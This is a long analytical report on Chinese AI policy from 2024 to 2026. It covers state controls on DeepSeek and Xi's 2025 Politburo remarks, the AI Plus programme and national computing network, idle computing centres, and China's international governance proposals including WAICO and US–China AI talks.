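These controls were partly new. In 2024 the founder of another Chinese AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing, so officials were already worried about such travel before R1. The screening of DeepSeek's investors is more clearly a result of the company's success, since few people had tried to invest in it before.

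Even so, DeepSeek kept some distance from local officials. In mid-February Zhejiang's party secretary, Wang Hao, held a symposium for the province's technology companies, and DeepSeek was not on the attendee list. Trivium China (2025) thought the company had probably declined the invitation, perhaps because the province could do little about DeepSeek's main problem, a shortage of computing power.

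In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that leading engineers at other private firms were also being asked to give their passports to their employers. The formal reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. By then Beijing was treating private AI researchers' knowledge as worth protecting, and later that year it proposed limits on exporting AI technology.

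### What Xi told the Politburo

The study session of 25 April was about "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured. Xinhua's summary of Xi's remarks had self-reliance and practical application in its title. As summarized, the remarks were more specific than those he made in 2018.

| Topic | October 2018 | April 2025 |
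|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | Current state and trends of AI | Development and supervision of AI |
| Technology to master | "Core technologies", unnamed | High-end chips and basic software |
| Main uses | Industry, public services and public security | Industry and scientific research |
| Role of companies | Foster leading AI companies | Companies lead research and its application |
| Risks | Prevent risks, study legal and ethical problems | Write laws faster, set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
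| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | Aid to developing countries, common rules and standards |

Xi wanted China to concentrate on chips and software and to build a system that was 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which DigiChina explains as free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. For a company like DeepSeek, this would mean being able to train a model on Chinese chips programmed with Chinese software, so that an American export ban could not stop the work.

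Xi credited the party with a "systematic leap" in the country's overall AI strength, but admitted that shortcomings and weaknesses (短板弱项) remained in basic theory and key core technologies. This admission appears in the Chinese text and in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. It is missing from CSET's translation, in which Xi only asks the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", without identifying them.

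The admission fits DeepSeek's own position. R1 ran on a stock of American chips, and Liang had said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Two years later, in comments widely attributed to him that Bloomberg could not verify, he was still talking about reliance on Nvidia and China's lag behind the United States. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could get close to the frontier with the chips they had, but it did not increase their supply of chips.

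Xi said China's advantages in applying AI were plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. He called for support through government procurement, taxes, finance and education. Much of this was in the 2018 text, but ChinaTalk notes that the stress on application moved up into the title and opening summary. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing for DigiChina, concluded that China thought it could win its competition with the United States through adoption of AI. She saw no change of strategy after DeepSeek. Xi focused on industry and research and dropped the long 2018 passage on using AI in housing, elder care, policing and other services, though this doesn't mean that the police had lost interest in AI.

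The largest addition is a paragraph on risk, which Xi had covered in 2018 in two sentences at the end of a passage on public services. In 2025 he asked for laws, application rules and ethical standards to be drawn up quickly, and for a system to monitor the technology, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. He named no particular danger. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan revised in February 2025, so Xi was endorsing existing ideas. TC260's emergency guide followed in September and the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in October. Both fit his instructions, though officials may have been preparing them already.

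Xi did not use the term "general AI", which the Politburo had introduced two years earlier. The readout does not mention DeepSeek or open-source models, and Helen Toner noticed that it also leaves out reasoning models and agents. The leadership may have dropped the term because it no longer saw general AI as a separate goal, or because by 2025 "AI" was widely understood to include systems like ChatGPT, but the text gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

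Agents did come up four days later at the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, which houses more than 100 companies. Xi sat in on a discussion there about how next-generation agents might evolve on their own, and said that AI was "entering a phase of explosive growth", according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025). Xinhua mentioned that DeepSeek was less than 200 kilometres away, but Xi's visit to the incubator instead suited a policy meant for the whole industry.

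Provincial leaders responded at once. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions, and that Wang Hao promised a new computing system and faster work on AI Plus. Such public declarations of loyalty, or *biaotai* (表态), take little effort and come after most important speeches.

### Surprise, or plans already under way

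The Carnegie Endowment writes that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by DeepSeek's success and responded with new confidence. No official has publicly described such a reaction, but officials' behaviour gives the idea some support. They screened DeepSeek's investors and reportedly restrained its publicity only once it was famous. A government that expected a national champion would probably have protected it sooner. City governments had had access to V3 for weeks, but they rushed to install DeepSeek's models only after R1 caused a sensation abroad.

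The policies themselves are harder to attribute to surprise. AI Plus dated from 2024, the guidance on state funds and the premier's invitation both came before R1, and the Bank of China's programme must have been well advanced by 20 January. Wagner and Zhou thought that the April session gave more emphasis to the existing approach to safety without changing its direction. Not every analyst thought the session showed confidence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read Xi's call for domestic chips as a response to an "existential threat" from falling behind, made worse by planned American limits on where advanced AI could be developed.

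Officials most likely knew that DeepSeek was good but did not foresee how strongly the rest of the world would react. R1 then settled which model they would adopt and made them much more protective of DeepSeek. It gave them little reason to change their aims, because their policy of spreading AI through the economy needed a cheap model that anyone could install.

R1 may also have determined when the Politburo met. ChinaTalk points out that if party staff began organizing the session in January, they would have been ready by April after a few months of preparation. However, the timing would also fit if V3 had prompted the session, and ChinaTalk suggests the session may have had another purpose, to brief the leadership on the new funding programmes.

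## AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan: spreading AI through the economy

The city governments that installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025 were carrying out a year-old national policy. Premier Li Qiang announced the policy, AI Plus, on 5 March 2024 in his annual work report to the legislature. The text of his speech, in Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), includes a promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative", though some accounts trace the policy to a later economic conference. The name was new even to specialists, according to Trivium China's *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024).

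Li mentioned AI Plus in only part of a sentence, in a passage on the digital economy where he also promised to digitalize manufacturing and services, build smart cities and "digital villages", and create a nationally unified computing system. The name recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through the economy.

### The State Council's plan

The government took almost 18 months to publish a full plan. The State Council (2025) released it as a set of opinions on 26 August 2025, naming six fields in which AI should spread: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

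The State Council's list covers most areas of Chinese life. Scientists would get large models built for research, and factories would use AI in design, testing and production. Consumers would buy connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearable devices. The council also wanted virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, and AI companionship for old people. Officials would use AI for paperwork, public tenders, disaster warnings and policing the internet.

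The council expected some harm to employment. It asked officials to use AI to assess the risk, to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs, and to promote agents for dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs.

The AI Plus policy put the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) in charge of coordination and required every region to adapt the programme to local conditions. Ministries then wrote plans for their own industries. The NDRC (2025) wrote the energy plan with the energy regulator. In the manufacturing plan, which CSET has translated, the ministries aim for "deep application" of three to five general-purpose large models, alongside specialized models for every sector.

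### What the 70 and 90 per cent targets measure

The best-known part of the opinions calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The opinions also say that China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035, but they set no numerical target for that year.

The council did not say what the percentages are a share of. If they are a share of devices, manufacturers could meet the target largely by adding AI features to new phones and cars, whether or not anyone used them. A target for the share of companies would be much harder to meet, because a firm has to reorganize work around AI to get much out of it.

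They could also be a share of people. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or about 43 per cent of the population, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By June 2026 the official count was above 700 million. At that pace it would be roughly a billion, or about 70 per cent, by the end of 2027. On this reading the target is within reach, though someone who asks a chatbot one question a month may count the same as someone who works with an agent all day.

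On any of these readings, officials would measure how widely people have or use AI, not how much it adds to output or how good Chinese models are.

### A power grid for computing

Widespread use of AI takes a lot of computing power, and the State Council's main response was to link the country's data centres in a national network. CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启* (2026) compares it to the electricity grid. A company could buy computing from the network and pay only for what it uses, just as households buy electricity instead of running their own generators. The user describes a task, and software breaks it into parts and finds a centre with suitable chips.

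This project began before ChatGPT's release. By February 2022 the government had approved eight national computing hubs. Several are in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, and are meant to process data for the crowded east coast. Inner Mongolia is attractive because green electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, the air is cold enough to cool the machines for nearly ten months a year, and data reaches Beijing in no more than five milliseconds, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

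Most of China's AI computing capacity was still outside central control at the end of 2025. The National Data Administration counted 1,590 exaflops in the country (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Its national platform could schedule 110 exaflops, or about 7 per cent if both figures count the same kind of computing. Total capacity grew to 2,185 exaflops by June 2026.

Computing power also differs from electricity in some ways. Electricity is the same whichever power station makes it, but software written for one kind of chip may run badly or not at all on another. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips have to be close together and well connected. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) points out that a poorly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may achieve less than a finely tuned one of 200.

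A network of scattered centres is therefore better suited to running finished models than to training new ones at the frontier. AI Plus mostly requires running models for hospitals, factories and offices. The council also asked for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help with training.

### Subsidies, pilot zones and state-owned companies

Local governments give companies vouchers that lower the cost of renting computing power. They also run AI laboratories and pilot zones. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes these tools along with state investment funds, including the 60 billion yuan AI fund created around the time of DeepSeek's rise. RAND expected the support to speed up Chinese AI, but attributed most of the industry's growth to private companies and considered officials' allocation of chips wasteful.

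Some subsidies favour Chinese hardware. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in a DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan, reports that subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese chips. The Ministry of Finance has also proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when agencies compare bids. These measures help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but they can hinder the spread of AI if they leave hospitals or factories with slower machines and less mature software.

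Pilot zones are useful where existing law is an obstacle. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the example of driverless cars. Chinese regulators set aside areas for testing, authorized trials, and wrote rules on liability and insurance as they went. By March 2026 robotaxis had expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, where companies had started years earlier.

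Beijing can order state-owned companies to adopt AI more easily than it can any other part of the economy. On 28 January 2026 Pang Xiaogang, a vice-chairman of the commission that supervises these companies, said they would become major drivers of AI Plus. The commission was preparing a 2026–2030 AI strategy for them (Zhong, 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*).

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the same forum that about 28 per cent of Chinese organizations' computing is in the cloud, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, partly because state firms and government agencies prefer their own servers. This spreads scarce chips across many small data centres, which use them less efficiently than Alibaba or Huawei would. An order to adopt AI could make this worse if every state firm responds by buying its own servers.

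### How much China is spending

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) in data centres over five years. The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* describes the money as "earmarked", which is too strong. Officials were still at an early stage of discussion and could change the details, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, a more detailed summary of the Bloomberg report.

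Under the plan, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and link them into one network by 2028. At least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. The government would pay mainly by issuing debt, including bonds that run for more than ten years. NDTV Profit's *China Readying $295-Billion Blueprint To Power National AI Grid* adds that the government had already required new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

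The NDRC gave a larger figure on 31 July. It expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Private spending may explain the difference, since the plan Bloomberg described leaves it out.

Yearly averages make the sums easier to compare:

| Spending | Period | Per year |
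|---|---|---|
| Reported state plan for data centres, 2 trillion yuan | Five years | About $59 billion |
| NDRC forecast for computing networks, 4 trillion yuan | 2026–2030 | About $118 billion |
| Capital spending by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 2026 | About $100 billion |
| AI spending by leading American technology companies | 2026 | About $725 billion |

The rows can't be added up because the NDRC's forecast probably includes the state plan and some of the private spending. The four Chinese companies nearly tripled their capital spending in two years, from about $35 billion in 2024, according to estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). In 2026 they alone were on course to spend more than the state plan's annual average. American companies were spending about 12 times as much as the state plan and seven times as much as the four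 Chinese companies.

Chinese data centres cost less to build because labour, components and construction are cheaper. But domestic chips cancel much of that advantage. Goldman Sachs, cited by UDN, estimated that the same amount of computing requires two to four times as much capital with domestic chips as with imported ones. If that ratio held for the state plan, $59 billion a year spent on domestic equipment would buy as much computing as $15 billion to $30 billion a year spent on imported equipment.

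### The Five-Year Plan and Xi's January speech

The legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* has the full text in English.

The planners devoted one chapter to supplying computing power, algorithms and data, and another to using them, where they wrote that China should "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". They encouraged government agencies to buy computing services and companies to lease computing power, and wanted lower costs for small firms. They promised only feasibility studies on ultra-large clusters.

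The plan mentions general AI in only half a sentence. The planners encouraged innovation in AI that handles images and sound as well as text, in agents, in robots and in groups of cooperating machines, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The next sentence is about industry, where they wanted "high-value application scenarios" to drive the use and improvement of models.

Beijing's city government had already used the phrase in May 2023, when it promised to explore new paths to general AI. But the State Council had left the term out of its AI Plus opinions, and a five-year plan carries more weight than a city's measures. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, noticed that Li Qiang didn't mention general AI in his work report that month, and concluded that officials saw it as a longer-term goal. The term is ambiguous, so officials who use it may not expect AI to match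 people.

Xi had used stronger language two months earlier. On 20 January he told ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the arrival of the internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relies on a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

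Xi was opening a course on the party's latest plenum and the coming Five-Year Plan, not an event about AI, as the official title in CCTV's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026) shows. He also warned the provinces against reckless spending and told them to suit their use of AI to local conditions, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). The comparisons suggest that he expected AI to transform the economy over many years, but they don't refer to any particular model or date.

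### Old policy or a response to frontier models

Much of AI Plus would probably exist even without ChatGPT. The government had been promoting digital technology under the name "Digital China" since 2015, and it approved the computing hubs before ChatGPT came out. Robotaxi trials also began before the current generation of language models. The United States Studies Centre treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 AI plan.

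Some of the money is meant to stimulate the economy. The computing network is one of "Six Networks", together with water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presents them as a way to support a weak economy, with more than 7 trillion yuan of investment expected across the six and related areas in 2026. Building data centres creates demand for steel, cable and construction, so the government has a reason to build them even if AI stops improving.

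Large models still changed the programme. The State Council could hardly have set a national target for AI agents in 2021, when agents weren't yet good enough for ordinary offices to use. The opinions also cover synthetic training data, services built on rented models, and an open-source community, all of which follow from how companies build and distribute large models. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS argues that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and the jump from six mentions to 52 supports her view.

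Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), published in the autumn before the Five-Year Plan, argues that frontier research and adoption are inseparable parts of one strategy, and rejects the idea that China puts applications first. In its account, adoption brings growth and political support, while research opens the way to AGI. The State Council did ask for both. Its opinions have a section on basic theory, new model architectures and more efficient training, and Li Qiang told a State Council study session in February 2026 to plan ahead for new technologies and pathways, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

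But the foundation overstates its case when it reads the passages on agents and smart devices as a target for "applied AGI". A phone assistant that books train tickets would count towards the 70 per cent. The council set a numerical target and a deadline for adoption, but not for frontier research. A ministry could meet every numerical target in the opinions with models well behind the American ones.

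Large models most likely gave an existing policy a much more useful technology to spread. They also made computing power a national priority. They did not turn AI Plus into a programme for building the world's most capable model, which remained mostly the work of private companies.

### Idle computing centres

Local governments responded to the demand for computing by building AI computing centres, often without customers. By June 2026 China had more than 500 in operation and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). An institute belonging to the server maker Inspur estimated that the centres used about 30 per cent of their computing power on average. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted 3.8 billion chip-hours of supply in 2025, of which 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent, were used.

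Other figures are less reliable. A JPMorgan report cited an estimate that up to 80 per cent of Chinese data centres might be idle, but Guancha objects that this mixes AI centres with ordinary web hosting, cloud services and supercomputers. Whether a centre's "utilization" is high can also depend on what is measured: how many racks contain machines, how many machines are switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use contributes to training, or how much computing customers pay for.

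One centre in a western city had room for about 1,000 chips, but fewer than half of its racks were occupied, and the installed servers ran at under 30 per cent of capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

Officials may have sensible reasons to build such centres. Huxiu explains that their superiors judge them by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing power, whereas companies care about the price per chip-hour, occupancy and the cost of running a model. An official can therefore meet these targets even if nobody uses the centre. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 towns and counties were winning data centre projects from some major cities.

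At the same time, the biggest AI companies couldn't get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no chips in its cloud were idle. Huxiu put China's demand for domestic AI chips at more than 4.2 million a year and the capacity of the country's main chipmaker at about 2.6 million. Chinese companies were investing heavily in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. They could not simply move their computing work to half-empty centres in western China, because these often had the wrong chips, poor connections or immature software.

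The national network is supposed to reduce the waste by sending jobs to unused machines. CCTV claimed in June that linking centres had raised use from under 50 per cent to full load in one supercomputing network of just over 30 centres. The claim appears alongside comments from an executive of a company involved. It doesn't show that linking will work for hundreds of weaker centres, and the national estimates of use were still far below full load.

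In the speech that launched AI Plus, Li Qiang also asked officials to prevent overcapacity and "poor-quality, redundant development" in key sectors. The Five-Year Plan calls for "orderly" construction of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as the central government trying to regain control over where it is built. She thinks American chip controls gave planners another reason to reduce waste, because the state can do little to speed up chip engineering but can make better use of the chips it has.

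On 9 October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a sterner warning in guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The two bodies told officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors, and said those responsible for major losses would be held accountable (Reuters, 2026). The warning covers all high-tech sectors, not just AI.

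The same guidelines order full implementation of AI Plus, more computing power, and new test bases for AI in industry, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). Mayors must therefore avoid wasteful data centres without appearing slow to support AI. Building too little can hurt a mayor's career immediately, while losses on an empty data centre may emerge only after the mayor has moved to another post.

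Six weeks later, Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, said at an industry meeting in Shanghai that there was both a surplus and a shortage of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

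## China's proposals for international AI governance

Chinese leaders began making proposals on AI governance to other governments in 2023, before the AI Plus plan listed global cooperation as the last of its six fields. The first proposal was a list of principles. China then agreed to two texts on AI risk with Western governments, and by July 2026 it had brought together 29 countries to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

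The texts differ in how much attention they give to frontier capabilities and to poorer countries:

| Text | Frontier capabilities | Access and development for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Not separated from other AI | A main theme: equal rights to develop and use AI |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Defined, with a warning of catastrophic harm | A few passages |
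| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | None, as it covers one military decision | None |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk tests and grading for AI in general | A main theme: infrastructure, training and open source |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | None in official summaries | The organization's first priority |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Rapid progress and loss of control, but no particular model or ability | Part of one of four themes, and all the new pledges |

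### The Initiative and the Bletchley declaration

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups of countries and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports the day before. The text was probably finished by then, but the original controls, imposed a year earlier, had already given China reason to object.

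The Initiative also calls on governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk, and on developers to build systems that people can monitor and trace. It says AI must always remain under human control, a phrase Xi was still using three years later. It supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations.

Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science, represented China at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that defined "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories warned that people could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" by misusing such models or failing to control them, and were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

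China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, accepting language about losing control of advanced models almost a year before TC260 published the first edition of its safety framework. But the British hosts had led the drafting, and the declaration did not require anyone to test or limit a model. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing models before release. Chinese officials also attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

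### Why the Geneva talks stalled

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to the talks at their summit in California the previous November. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

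The United States had sent people to discuss the technology, while a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the risks of advanced AI and its misuse, including by China. The Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, which were the subject that mattered most to the Chinese side.

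Yang's delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the NDRC and the CAC, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain the failure. The disagreement over the agenda was harder to overcome. Beijing suspected Washington of using safety to protect its lead, because Washington proposed joint safety work while withholding chips. The Americans saw the chip controls as a security measure. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round under Biden.

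China and the United States found it easier to agree on general texts. In 2024 they co-sponsored two non-binding resolutions in the UN General Assembly, an American one on trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. China's agreement was new, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment two years earlier. The commitment is narrow. It leaves each side free to use AI to track submarines or warn of an attack, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it. It also has little to do with frontier models, since a much simpler automated system could launch a missile.

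### A network in place of a safety institute

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and foreign officials wanted to know whom to talk to in China. They got an answer in February 2025, when Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the AI summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

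*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of accounts of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In it, Paul Triolo describes CnAISDA as a network of organizations. He sees a division of labour developing among Chinese safety bodies, in which the Shanghai laboratory builds tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work on which risks to test for and on international standards.

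Foreign researchers have several competent counterparts in China, but none clearly has the power to act on its findings. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating competitors' models. CnAISDA can represent China in discussions of frontier risk, but its creation did not give the country a national evaluator.

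Premier Li Qiang introduced the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference a year earlier, on 26 July 2025. The Trump administration had published a plan for winning the AI race three days before, and many foreign reports contrasted the two. But China timed its announcement to the conference, so the dates are weak evidence of a quick response to the American plan.

The 2025 plan has 13 points, most of them about spreading AI through shared infrastructure, data, open-source technology, common standards and help for developing countries. The section on safety calls for risk assessments, graded management, testing and sharing threat information. These measures could apply to a frontier model, but the plan doesn't set a capability level at which stricter treatment would begin.

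### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li also proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference. Xi first spoke about it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, where he said it could set governance rules and make AI a public good, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

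Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No major Western democracy signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among the countries that joined on 31 July. By 9 November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua.

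A council of WAICO's members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The organization is independent of the United Nations, although its founders invoke the UN Charter and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The 2023 Initiative had suggested an institution within the UN framework. Guterres nevertheless called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

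Xinhua listed three priorities for the organization a few days after the signing:

- helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, promoting AI Plus abroad and building open-source communities
- supporting the UN's role and a fairer system of global governance.

Officials also assured governments that joining WAICO would not unnecessarily constrain their AI development or affect their cooperation with others. This would reassure countries that also buy American technology. The assurance also suggests that WAICO will not inspect developers or restrict dangerous models, and official summaries of the agreement mention no such powers.

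Military AI is also outside WAICO's remit. Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement, carried by Mail.ru, refers to common approaches to governance, standards and safe development for civilian purposes only. WAICO could still influence how members use AI, because a ministry that adopts a recommended standard may find it easier to buy products that already meet that standard.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to ratify. Russia also accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was still speaking of getting the organization into operation, so there was little work to judge it by.

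### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. He made four main points, on open innovation, safety, cultural diversity and global governance (Xi 2026, *Full text*). On safety, he largely repeated what he had told the Politburo in April 2025, and said AI must always be under human control. Near the end, he called for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control".

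Rebecca Arcesati writes in a DigiChina forum on the speech that this is his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. At a Politburo study session in January, he had used the term for future technologies in general. She also points out that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and freedom from foreign technology, and that the speech doesn't show that leaders worry about AI pursuing its own goals.

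Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Chinese officials often make this complaint about American export controls. His remarks resemble the Chinese position in Geneva, which is that AI is dangerous but that the danger does not justify keeping chips or models from other countries.

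Beijing was finding this position harder to maintain at home. The Business Times reports that officials had recently discussed the security risks of powerful Chinese models with Alibaba and other companies, and had raised restricting foreign access as one option.

All of Xi's new pledges were to help other countries, mostly developing ones. China would offer 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the League of Arab States, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather warning system. That is 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world, which is useful to individual officials and engineers but far too few to close the gap in AI skills.

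Other agencies published supporting documents around the conference. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the NDRC promised scientific public goods for the Global South, and that the CAC's proposal on governing AI agents has a section on respecting different governance models. That principle would appeal to governments that don't want to adopt American or European rules, and would also protect China's own system of content control.

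### Xi, Trump and an unmatched record

The United States and China resumed direct talks on AI in 2026, amid tension over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Donald Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

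An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other and officials there had to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. To use it well, both governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how to report one and how serious it must be. Graylin and colleagues report that speakers at a session in Shanghai had proposed such shared terms and thresholds. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced the risk of clashes between the American and Soviet navies while the two countries remained adversaries.

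After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers that name because "artificial" sounds fake to him, so the agreement doesn't imply a joint forecast that AI will surpass people.

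Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI.

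For the first day or so, there was no American record to compare with the Chinese one; the White House had not released a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the meeting. CNA found that AI chips came up neither in Trump's opening remarks nor in the Chinese readout, although the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls three days earlier. The Chinese record is therefore good evidence of what Xi wanted the public to know he had asked for, but weak evidence of what Trump agreed to. Trump's comments in September suggest he was willing to discuss incidents but not to accept limits on American development.

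### A bid for influence, or concern about risk

Many foreign analysts see China's proposals mainly as a way to gain influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China is courting countries in the Global South to help it set the rules for AI. China's models make its offer more attractive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released just before the conference, is close to the American frontier and costs much less to run than the leading American models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China also sees WAICO as a way to get developing countries to build on Chinese technology, but she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining support.

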